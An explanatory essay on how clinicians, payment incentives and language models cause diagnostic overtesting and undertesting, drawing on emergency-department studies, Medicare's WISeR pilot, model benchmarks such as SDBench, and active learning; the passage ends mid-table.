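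Whether $400,000 is too much for an extra correct diagnosis depends on how much the diagnosis helps the patient. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) uses a common limit of $150,000 per year of life gained. By that standard, each extra correct diagnosis would have to add about 2.7 years of life to be worth the cost.

This kind of waste can be hard to see in an average. Suppose an earlier $2,000 test had raised accuracy from 50% to 90%, at a cost of $5,000 per extra correct diagnosis. Together, the two tests cost about $9,900 per extra correct diagnosis, which sounds reasonable, but the second test alone costs $400,000 per extra correct diagnosis.

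Blame can also push a system to test too much. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* observes that people mainly think of diagnostic error as a missed disease, and that patients know less about the harm of overdiagnosis. A missed heart attack is an identifiable event that sometimes leads to a lawsuit. It is still a top malpractice claim, according to Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*. A patient who has a complication after an unnecessary angiogram may never learn that the test was unnecessary. If developers build a training signal from complaints and incident reports, it will contain many of the misses and few of the needless tests. A system trained on it would act as if needless tests did no harm, and would order them even when disease was very unlikely.

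A system that counts costs only in money may also test too much. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* (Xu, Hom and colleagues, 2019) lists other consequences of unnecessary testing in hospital, including broken sleep, a risk of delirium, anaemia caused by medical care, and increased mortality. If the system counts only the few dollars a blood test costs, it may order the test every day. It may also choose the wrong test. An MRI scan usually costs more than a CT scan but involves no X-rays, so a system that compared only prices would expose some patients to radiation to save money.

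A system may also test too much if its owner earns from tests. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model of a doctor's decision, any private gain from a test offsets part of its cost, which lowers the probability of disease at which the doctor orders it. The same would hold for software. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, distinguish AI tools paid for per use from those paid for with a share of some financial result. They warn that paying per use for AI screening for diabetic eye disease, their example of the first kind, risks unnecessary screening. A company that supplied both the test and the system that ordered it would have an even stronger reason to set a low threshold for testing.

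A system can also overtest without being rewarded for it, if it learns to imitate doctors who ordered too many tests. Islam, Poly and colleagues (2021), in *Deep into Laboratory*, trained a neural network on 1,463,837 Taiwanese prescriptions from 2013. The network used a patient's age, sex, diagnoses and drugs to predict which of 315 laboratory tests the doctor had ordered. When given one visit where the doctor had ordered a particular test and one where the doctor had not, it scored the first higher about 94% of the time, averaged over the tests.

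Islam and colleagues present the network as a way to recommend appropriate tests and reduce both overuse and underuse. But they trained it to predict what doctors ordered, and they acknowledge that doctors often order the wrong tests. A network that matched every order would repeat every unnecessary one. In their example, the network chose the same 12 tests as the doctor for an 80-year-old man, but that agreement doesn't show that he needed all 12. The training data also left out every visit without a laboratory test, so the network had no examples of a doctor ordering none.

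### Pressures to test too little

A cost penalty can prevent overtesting, but one that is too high causes undertesting. Suppose 2% of patients with certain symptoms are having a heart attack, and a $2,000 test would identify all of them without error. A system that sends everyone home is already right 98% of the time, so the test raises its accuracy by only two percentage points. If the designers value a correct diagnosis at $50,000, the test is worth 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, which is less than its price, so the system never orders it and misses every heart attack.

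A lower penalty would fix this example, but the system would also order more useless tests for minor conditions. The underlying problem is that a missed heart attack lowers accuracy no more than a false alarm does. If the designers put a separate value of $500,000 on finding a heart attack, the test would be worth $10,000, and they could keep the stricter penalty for everything else. A fixed budget per case has a similar weakness, since it allows a patient with a rash as many tests as a patient with chest pain.

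A system that commits early to one hypothesis can test too little, even if the costs are right. Suppose a patient has nausea and mild discomfort, and the system concludes that the cause is almost certainly acid reflux. It puts the chance of a serious illness at 0.3%, when the true figure for such patients is 5%. With the test and treatment from the worked example, the system calculates that testing is worth nothing, but it would actually be worth about 0.40 units per patient, ten times its value at 1% prevalence. The error also tends to last, because without the test the system gets no result that could correct its estimate.

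A system that tracks only its leading diagnosis cannot identify an unlikely alternative that is dangerous enough to check. Listing the probabilities of the possible diagnoses helps only if the small probabilities are accurate.

Payers can also benefit financially from fewer services. Jain and colleagues warn that AI tools that generate revenue from savings may override clinicians' judgement and deny care. They cite a ProPublica investigation of an algorithm that insurers could adjust to increase denials, with a promised saving of $3 for every $1 spent on the algorithm.

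### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The US government is trying out this kind of payment in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, which began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model mainly covers treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, so it offers more evidence about incentives than about diagnostic tests.

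The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the WISeR pilot in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). A doctor can request approval in advance, or provide the service and face a review before payment. Private companies that use AI or similar technology carry out the reviews and can ask the doctor for supporting documents. Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of "averted expenses", which is money that Medicare doesn't spend.

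A Senate Finance Committee (2026) background paper argues that this gives the companies a financial reason to refuse requests. The pilot has safeguards against that, which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A human clinician must review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. But the appeal rule works only when somebody appeals, so it can't help patients whose doctors have stopped submitting requests.

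Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that, in the first study of the pilot's effects, patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections in the first six months than trends elsewhere would predict. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) reports no significant change in the use of services outside the pilot, which makes a general fall in medical care a less likely explanation.

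Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A 15% drop is consistent with either a successful programme or a harmful one. The drop also doesn't show that the companies' AI or payment terms caused it, because paperwork alone can discourage doctors from requesting care.

Records from the first months show many administrative problems. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit, including reports of delays, denials and harm to patients. Hanson reports that Medicare's administrators warned one company about 459 overdue decision letters and another about "denial patterns that raise questions". In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone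 was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. The warning letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care, and the companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April the government postponed two of the services, including deep brain stimulation. In July the Senate defeated an attempt to end the pilot in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a spending bill that would cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. As of early December 2026, WISeR is still running under a temporary funding law that expires on December 11, and the next spending bill could end the pilot.

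### Doctors who test the wrong patients

Paying per test should lead to too many tests, and paying for savings should lead to too few. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found doctors making both errors in the same emergency department. Their 2022 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* covers 246,265 visits to a top-ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Patients had a stress test or an angiogram within ten days of 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tested then had a stent or bypass operation to treat a blocked artery.

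The researchers trained a model on the tested patients to predict who would go on to have that treatment, using 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived. They applied it to patients whose records were not used to train it. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% needed treatment, compared with 55% of the highest-risk tenth.

On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life gained, which is below the usual limit of $150,000. But for the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients it cost $1,352,466, and for the highest-risk fifth only $46,017. By this measure 62% of the tests were not worth their cost.

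Undertesting is harder to show, because untested patients have no test results. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons to leave out the others. They could see how a patient looked and read the heart tracing, which the main model didn't use. Mullainathan and Obermeyer take this objection seriously. If the model's predictions were right, testing its high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 positives, when doctors had found only 266 in the whole evaluation group. Adding heart tracings, where available, lowered predicted risk for 97.5% of patients.

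So the researchers looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test if the risk of death or another serious heart problem exceeds 2%. Among the untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had such an event. This group made up only 0.15% of untested patients, but event rates were high enough to justify considering a test for the riskiest 6.9%.

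Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in high-risk untested patients who did not get a heart tracing. Of these patients, 4.3% had a serious event, more than twice the guideline threshold. If doctors had recognised the danger but judged the patients too frail for treatment, they would at least have ordered a tracing, which is cheap and harmless.

The strongest evidence comes from a natural experiment in which doctors tested more on some shifts than on others, and a patient's arrival time largely determined which shift they got. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health for patients as a whole, but it lowered the highest-risk patients' chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. Predicted risk differed slightly between shifts, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give, but the result is hard to explain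 if doctors were already testing the right people.

General pressure to test less would not have solved the problem. Doctors on the lowest-testing shifts tested a smaller share of the lowest-risk patients than doctors on the highest-testing shifts (0.4% versus 3.0%), but also a smaller share of the highest-risk patients (5.8% versus 32.3%). In a simulation of better choices, the total number of tests fell by 47%, and 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors had not tested. Less detailed national Medicare records showed the same pattern of overtesting and undertesting.

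### Imitating doctors or correcting them

A model trained to predict these doctors' orders would learn their mistakes. The doctors gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom of a heart attack. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. The model would also give chest pain too much weight, and it would often miss patients whose risk showed up in old laboratory results instead.

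Training a system to predict doctors' test orders would also not reward it for learning the finer differences in risk. In one comparison, the simple statistical model that best predicted doctors' orders used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. The extra risk information in the larger model did not help predict what doctors would order.

Imitation can make undertesting worse. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a doctor would order a test and recommends one whenever that chance is above 50%. For a typical patient in the highest-risk group, the estimate would be about 38%, so the model would recommend no test. Doctors who followed it would go from testing some of these patients to testing very few. A lower cut-off would lead to tests for more of these patients, but also for more of the low-risk patients with chest pain.

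The alternative is to train a model on test results. Xu and colleagues did this for laboratory tests at three university hospitals, with data on 191,506 patients. Their models predicted whether a result would be normal, using only information available before the test was ordered. At Stanford, 47% of basic metabolic panels were repeats within 24 hours, as were 6.7% of tests for glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar that can't change meaningfully in a day.

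Out of every 100 troponin tests, the model predicted that 57 would be normal, and it was wrong about 4 of them. Skipping those 57 would save a lot of blood and money, but any of the 4 abnormal results might be a sign of a heart attack. The main analysis used the same target for every test, 95% accuracy in normal predictions, although missing an abnormal troponin result may matter far more than missing an abnormal magnesium result. Xu and colleagues note that hospitals can adjust the target, and they intend the predictions to inform doctors, who would still decide whether to test. Hospitals would also need to check the models locally, because while most worked fairly well at the other hospitals, the one for albumin, a blood protein, became much less accurate when moved from Stanford to Michigan.

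Predicting test results can reveal unnecessary tests, but it can't by itself show which patients went without a necessary one, because the data include results only for tests that doctors ordered. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could address undertesting because they also knew what later happened to untested patients. A system meant to correct doctors needs the same kind of follow-up data. It also needs a suitable outcome to predict. Obermeyer asks whether an AI system for heart attacks should predict troponin, a change on the heart tracing or something else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used treatment after a test as the outcome, though some of the treated patients may not have needed treatment.

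They don't propose testing everyone their model flags. The natural experiment gives no evidence about patients whom even the highest-testing shifts wouldn't test, and doctors may know something about those patients that isn't in the records. Their more cautious estimate therefore assumes only that testing in the highest-risk group rises from about 18% to 32%, the rate the highest-testing shifts already reached. That alone would increase the total number of tests by 15.6%.

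## How much language models test in published studies

Two studies from October 2026 seem to conflict on how much language models test. In one, models planned care that cost about three times as much as the treating doctors' plans. In the other, models nearly always advised against care that patients didn't need. Much of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers posed the question.

### Open plans

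Dvir Aran of the Technion, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and colleagues gave 24 AI systems 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits in the United States. Each system read the patient's presenting information and wrote a plan of care, which the researchers compared with the treating physician's documented plan. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in *NEJM AI*.

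TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the notes came from MTSamples, a public collection of clinical notes, and that 20 of the systems were general-purpose language models. Separate language models extracted the orders from both sets of plans, and the researchers priced those orders at 2026 Medicare rates. The care recommended by the 20 general-purpose models cost $314 per visit on average, against $97 for the physicians. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. Tests came to $176 per visit for the models and $71 for the physicians, which accounts for $105 of the $217 gap. Referrals to specialists account for most of the rest. The systems built for medicine did not recommend less care than the general-purpose ones.

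The models added most of their extra tests at visits where the doctor had ordered none. Doctors ordered no tests at 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%). The models added tests at 45% to 79% of those visits, or roughly 60 to 105 of them. They mostly added common blood tests: a complete blood count, a comprehensive metabolic panel, glycated haemoglobin, thyroid-stimulating hormone and cholesterol.

These tests are cheap, but they often produce false alarms. A comprehensive metabolic panel contains 14 measurements. At the 5% false alarm rate used in the earlier example of 20 tests, about half of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. The $314 covers only the care written into the plan, so any testing cascade would add to that cost.

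Higher costs don't prove overtesting, though, because the study compares the models with what doctors did, and doctors also leave out tests that patients need. Aran and colleagues found that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and caught something the physician had omitted, so some of the extra money would have bought useful care. The study can't show how much, because nobody ran the recommended tests.

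The physicians had also seen the patient, while the models had only a note, which contains what its writer thought worth recording. A note may not show whether a patient looked well or looked grey and sweaty, and someone who knows less about a patient can reasonably want more tests. This limitation is realistic because many clinical AI tools work from notes, but the $217 gap reflects the models' information as well as their judgement.

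The study asked models for a complete plan, which may also overstate how many tests they would order step by step. A model that has to list every test in advance may include some that a doctor would order only after an earlier result came back abnormal.

Aran and colleagues tried to reduce the spending by telling the models to be cost-conscious, or even extremely unwilling to spend money. Both instructions lowered the cost of the plans, but neither removed the excess. The researchers compare the pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from blame. A language model can't be sued, but it may have learned the pattern from defensive doctors' writing, or from training that penalised missed diseases more than needless tests. The study doesn't distinguish between these causes.

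A smaller study of cancer patients found a similar pattern. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared two locally run models with a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to agree on each patient's treatment. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, suggested a PET-CT scan for several patients. It never recommended palliative treatment, which aims at comfort rather than cure, and instead put off that hard decision by suggesting a broader diagnostic search. The models were small and made other errors, including invented words such as "pulmocarcinoma", so the result may not apply to stronger models.

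### Named tests

Dean Ariel, a family doctor and researcher at the Israeli health provider Clalit, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University led the other October study, which appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They based it on Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. Blizovsky (2026) describes the design in a Hebrew article, *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests*. The team wrote 225 clinical scenarios based on 15 of the campaign's recommendations. Some scenarios described a patient who needed nothing, and matching ones added details that made the test or treatment appropriate.

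The matching helps detect a model that has simply learned to advise against everything. Such a model would be right about every patient who needed nothing but would fail every patient who needed care.

Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, found that six commercial models advised against care in 94.6% of scenarios where it was unnecessary and 0.6% of scenarios where it was needed. But the models recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and unnecessary thyroid ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses about small nodules found by chance.

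Those two tests may account for nearly all of the overtesting. If each of the 15 recommendations supplied the same number of responses, the two would contribute (28.3 + 42.8) ÷ 15 = 4.7 percentage points of the overall 5.4% error rate, and the other 13 would have an average error rate below 1%. The 5.4% average understates the risk for patients who ask about either of the two tests.

Ganguli and colleagues also studied heart tracings, given to older Americans at yearly check-ups, and measured a cascade of 6.1 extra tests, procedures, visits or diagnoses per 100 people. If 1,000 such people asked a model about a tracing and it recommended one to 283 of them, about 17 of these extra events would follow. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups of patients may differ.

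Ariel points out that the models made most of their errors where doctors also hesitate. The models may have learned bad practices from the medical literature, or some of their "errors" may be defensible positions in an unresolved dispute. In either case, the study scores a model against the campaign's recommendation. The disagreement between models is harder to excuse. Laban warned that on identical cases, the rate of unnecessary recommendations ranged from below 10% to 80% depending on the chatbot. A patient who gets a recommendation has no way of knowing where in that range the chatbot falls.

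The scenarios also left out patients who repeatedly ask for tests, a common reason for overtesting, so the 94.6% applies only to a model that isn't under that pressure. Ariel gives the example of someone with two weeks of stomach pain who wants a colonoscopy without a medical reason for one. The procedure requires sedation and can injure the bowel. In Gueta (2026), *Asking the Chat Whether to Get Tested?*, also in Hebrew, Ariel says that models have become much better at holding their position when they recognise a danger, but that people can still eventually persuade them to change it.

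### How both results can be true

The *Annals* study asked about one named service at a time, while the *NEJM AI* study asked for a whole plan. A small error rate per test can add up to a large error rate per plan. Suppose a model has a 5.4% chance of recommending any particular unneeded test, and that it considers 15 such tests for a patient, independently of one another. The chance that its plan includes at least one of them is

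1 − 0.946¹⁵ ≈ 57%.

That falls within the 45% to 79% range that Aran and colleagues found. With 11 candidate tests the figure would be 46%, and with 28 it would be 79%. Real decisions about tests aren't independent, because a model that orders one blood panel will probably order another. Still, the calculation shows that the same model could produce both results without changing its standards.

Naming a test probably also changes the standard the model applies. A model asked about thyroid ultrasound for a small nodule can draw on published advice about that subject, but one asked for a plan may fall back on the kind of list such plans usually contain. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) asked models about preventive services and compared the answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel. Newer models agreed with the panel much more often than older ones,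 and some ways of prompting raised agreement further. Most of the remaining disagreements occurred because models avoided a definite statement. This suggests that not knowing the guidelines is becoming less of a problem, at least when someone asks about them.

The definition of an extra test also differs between the two studies. Ariel and Laban's team decided in advance which patients needed the service. Aran and colleagues counted everything the model recommended beyond the physician's plan, including tests that a guideline would support. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving models the same notes twice, first to write an open plan and then to judge each test in that plan by name. If the models rejected many of their own recommendations, the open format would be the cause, and adding a review step might fix much of the problem.

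### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Unlike those two studies, Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) lets a model see a result and choose again. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, first released as a preprint in 2025, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The diagnosing agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

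A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only if the agent asks for it. Requests must be specific, so the Gatekeeper answers a request for a "CBC" (a complete blood count) but refuses one for "blood work". It doesn't interpret results or offer hints. If a finding would settle the diagnosis, the Gatekeeper reveals it only when the agent orders the exact test that shows it. A third model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

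The researchers also built MAI-DxO, a system that requests case information from this Gatekeeper. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, the second picks up to three tests per round, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth argues for cheaper alternatives and can veto expensive tests that are unlikely to help, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In some versions, the panel also sees an estimate of what its tests will cost and can cancel them.

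The table gives the preprint's main results. All the MAI-DxO versions in it use o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Who or what chose the tests | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
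| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The most useful comparison for overtesting is between o3 alone and MAI-DxO with a budget, which use the same underlying model. On its own, o3 spent $5,454 more per case and was right slightly less often. So a strong model ordered a lot of unnecessary testing, which a better procedure avoided. Telling models to save money had less effect in the *NEJM AI* study, perhaps because that instruction doesn't tell a model what each test costs or make it reconsider what it orders. The two studies used different patients and tasks, so this explanation needs to be tested directly.

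One case shows how the waste arose. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel considered poisons available in the hospital, so it asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient confirmed drinking it, and a targeted blood test supported the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

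More testing also improved accuracy somewhat. The combined panels cost $4,788 more per case than the budgeted version and were right 5.6 percentage points more often, or about $85,500 per additional correct diagnosis. Their cost includes every different test that any of the panels ordered, and a real patient would have to undergo all of them.

The physicians' score may not reflect how well they would do in ordinary practice. They were generalists working on cases that the journal had chosen for being difficult, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. The researchers also barred them from using search engines, reference works and AI, partly because the published answers were online. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table's figures for AI cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap in scores, since the AI systems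 tended to do better on the recent cases.

*Science* published the work in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on more than 300 unusual cases. The preprint had reported that it was four times as accurate.

### How the simulation handles missing results

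A published case report contains only the tests that the patient's doctors ordered, but an agent will often ask for others. In early trials, the simulator, called the Gatekeeper, answered these requests with "Not Available". The researchers found that this gave the agent clues, because it revealed which of the requested tests the real doctors had not ordered.

Bayes' rule shows how strong such a clue can be. Suppose an agent thinks lymphoma and tuberculosis equally likely. Suppose also that 90% of published lymphoma cases report a certain biopsy, compared with 20% of tuberculosis cases. If the agent asks for the biopsy and hears "Not Available", the probability of lymphoma falls to

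(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%.

The agent has nearly ruled out lymphoma without any test. It couldn't do this with a new patient, because nobody would have decided yet which tests to run. Its score would therefore be too high and its apparent costs too low. The same clue may be present whenever researchers replay old hospital records and withhold tests that the doctors never ordered, as in the abdominal-disease system that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained.

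The answer also discouraged sensible lines of enquiry that the original doctors had not followed. So the researchers had the Gatekeeper invent a realistic result whenever the file lacked one, without telling the agent. Physicians then reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and, after discussion, concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

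This largely deals with the leak, but it replaces missing evidence with a language model's estimate of what that evidence would have been. The Gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis and writes results that are consistent with the case. Real tests sometimes miss diseases or find abnormalities unrelated to the patient's illness. An agent that orders an off-path test in SDBench may therefore get a clearer answer than a doctor would, which would make agents that order many such tests look better than they are.

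### Whether an invented result can start a cascade

In principle, the benchmark can capture a cascade of follow-up tests. The Gatekeeper might invent a slightly raised liver enzyme, and the agent might respond by ordering an ultrasound and then a biopsy. The benchmark would add the price of each test to the agent's bill. However, invented results must fit the case, so they are less likely to include the irrelevant abnormalities that usually start a cascade in an otherwise healthy organ.

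The physicians in the preprint ordered 7.2 tests per case on average, which is enough to make false alarms common in real patients. A simulator could reproduce these false alarms by generating abnormal results at each test's known error rate and keeping the case consistent through the follow-up tests. It would also have to simulate the harm those tests can cause. Simulated patients currently can't bleed after a biopsy, so even a long series of follow-up tests only adds to the financial cost.

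### How SDBench counts costs

This benchmark uses monetary cost as a proxy for all the burdens of testing, including discomfort, danger and delay. It charges $300 for a physician visit, which covers any number of consecutive questions and examination findings and ends when the agent orders a test. A language model translates each order into standard US billing codes, and the system looks up the codes in a large American health system's 2023 price list. The system found a code for more than 98% of requests, and a language model estimated the price of the others.

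Under this pricing, further questions are free once a visit has started, but returning to the patient after a test result costs another $300, often more than a blood test. An agent can therefore save money by asking everything first and ordering tests in batches, even where a careful doctor would go back and ask about a surprising result. The preprint fairly describes its costs as first-order approximations. They are good enough to show that o3 alone spent about three times as much as the budgeted system, but they can't show which of the two would have been safer.

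### No healthy patients

Every patient in the journal's cases has a serious or interesting condition. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that the cases include no healthy people or benign complaints, and that they therefore couldn't measure the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy people wrongly diagnosed as ill.

The omission matters a great deal for ordinary clinics. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare, serious disease, two systems that each identify 80% of such diseases will both find 8 of the 10. A system that wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 1% of the other 990 patients raises about 10 false alarms. One that does so in 10% raises 99, and more than nine in ten of its serious diagnoses are wrong. Both systems would score 80% on a benchmark that included only patients with such diseases.

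The same gap makes overtesting hard to detect. Every case in SDBench has a disease to find, so persistence is rewarded. A good policy for a family practice has to recognise when a cough is not a sign of serious disease and stop investigating. If developers tune a system on cases where stopping early is usually a mistake, they may teach it to keep investigating patients who have nothing to find.

The public release of *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, supplements the journal's puzzles with a second set of cases drawn from MIMIC, a collection of anonymised hospital records. These cases are closer in form to discharge summaries, so they should include more everyday hospital illness. But a discharge summary normally describes someone whom doctors considered ill enough to treat in hospital. Measuring false positives would still require cases of people who came in worried but turned out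 to be well. The Gatekeeper also still makes up results that are missing from the record.

A simulated patient is also easier to deal with in other ways. The Gatekeeper answers history questions in clear clinical language, and it doesn't forget, lie or lose patience. Results arrive at once, so the patient never deteriorates while waiting for a scan. The preprint lists waiting times, test availability and limits on what insurers authorise among the factors a practical system would have to consider. Including them could change the best policy, since a test available now may be better than a slightly more accurate one next week.

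### Tests and care that models leave out

Most of these results show overtesting, but models also fail to order tests they need. In the preprint, weaker models often spent less because they considered too few diagnoses and so never ordered the tests needed to check for the right one. The researchers call this a false economy, and an evaluation that measured only cost would reward it.

*First, Do NOHARM*, a study released in January 2026 by researchers from Stanford and Harvard, tested 31 language models for dangerous advice on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40. Severely harmful recommendations appeared in up to 22.2% of cases. The number of errors can exceed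 the number of affected cases because one plan may contain several errors.

Most of the errors were omissions, in which a model failed to recommend something the patient needed. This category covers treatments, referrals and follow-up as well as tests, so it doesn't measure undertesting alone. Doctors had also already felt they needed advice on these cases, so error rates in routine visits may well be lower.

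These omissions seem to conflict with the 0.6% rate at which models wrongly advised against needed care in the *Annals* study. The question format may again be the reason. A model asked "should this patient have a scan?" only has to recognise that the scan is needed, whereas a model writing an open plan has to suggest the scan unprompted. Naming the test protects against both errors, because it brings up a test the model would have left out and prompts the model to reconsider one it would have added routinely.

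A plan can contain too many tests and still lack the right one. For example, adding a cholesterol test doesn't make up for a missing heart tracing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found emergency doctors making both errors at once, which they would have missed by only counting tests. Studies of language models need to score added and omitted tests separately for each patient, as the *Annals* team did for its 15 services.

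### Real clinics

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from notes, written scenarios or simulations. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) instead reports an experiment in two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received a language model's comments on it and could then revise it. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and said they were highly satisfied with the advice.

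The figures show that such advice changes care, though not that it makes patients better off. A model's tendency to overtest or undertest could therefore affect patients even when a human makes the final decision.

The experiment's method matters for judging whether a model's tests are worthwhile. The researchers knew of only two earlier studies of language-model support in working clinics, one of them unpublished, and both had judged the quality of care by reviewing records afterwards. A reviewer can check whether a plan fits what the health worker wrote down, but can't know about a symptom that the health worker missed or left out. In Kano, physicians at the clinics examined the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* also reports laboratory tests for common conditions, which provided a further check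 that didn't depend on anyone's notes.

That design can reveal wrong diagnoses and unhelpful tests within a visit, but harm from a testing cascade takes longer to appear. None of the studies described here randomly assigned patients to AI-chosen or doctor-chosen testing and then followed them to count complications, needless procedures and missed illnesses. Without such a trial, nobody can say whether the extra $217 of testing per visit in the *NEJM AI* study would do patients more good than harm.

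The trial would have to be much larger than the studies so far. Suppose doctor-chosen testing leads to a serious complication in 0.5% of patients, and AI-chosen testing doubles that to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation for the number of patients in each group is

16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where *p* is the average complication rate, here 0.75%, and *d* is the difference, 0.5 percentage points. The answer is about 4,800 patients per group. Two hundred notes are plenty for measuring a threefold difference in cost, but a doubling of serious complications would add only one extra case among 200 patients. The researchers would also need to follow the people whom the system sent home without any tests, since a missed illness may first come to light weeks later at a different hospital.

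## Active learning and the bias of chosen examples

A system's choices also skew the data that later models learn from. Researchers understand this problem best in active learning, where the system chooses training examples instead of tests for a patient.

### Uncertainty sampling

In the earlier example, a hospital can pay a cardiologist to read 1,000 of its 100,000 heart tracings. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes the usual procedure. The cardiologist labels a few tracings picked at random, and the system fits a classifier to those labels. The system then applies the classifier to all the unlabelled tracings and picks the one closest to the boundary between "ill" and "healthy". The cardiologist labels that tracing, the system refits the classifier, and the cycle repeats until the money runs out.

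Lewis and Gale named this method uncertainty sampling in their 1994 paper, *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. On a task of sorting newswire stories, people had to classify up to 500 times fewer stories by hand when they used it.

The savings can be that large because most randomly chosen labels add very little. Suppose everyone whose blood marker is above an unknown cut-off is ill and everyone below it is healthy. A label for a patient far from the cut-off only confirms what the other labels already imply. If a million patients are ranked by marker level, labelling the middle one rules out half the possible cut-offs, whatever the result. Twenty labels chosen this way are enough, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Finding the cut-off as precisely with randomly chosen patients would take about a million labels.

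The savings shrink when no available rule is perfect, which is usually the case with real data. If the best rule still misclassifies 10% of cases, then on some problems an active learner needs roughly a tenth as many labels as random choice to get very close to that rule, according to the bounds Dasgupta gives. That saving is still valuable, but it is much smaller than a reduction from a million labels to 20.

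### How a learner gets stuck

As the learner keeps picking cases near its boundary, the labelled set looks less and less like the population. This is called sampling bias, and it can leave the learner with the wrong boundary permanently. Dasgupta shows this with data on a single line, which could be the blood marker again:

| Marker level | Share of patients | True state |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 45% | Healthy |
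| Low | 5% | Ill |
| Middle | 5% | Lower half healthy, upper half ill |
| High | 45% | Ill |

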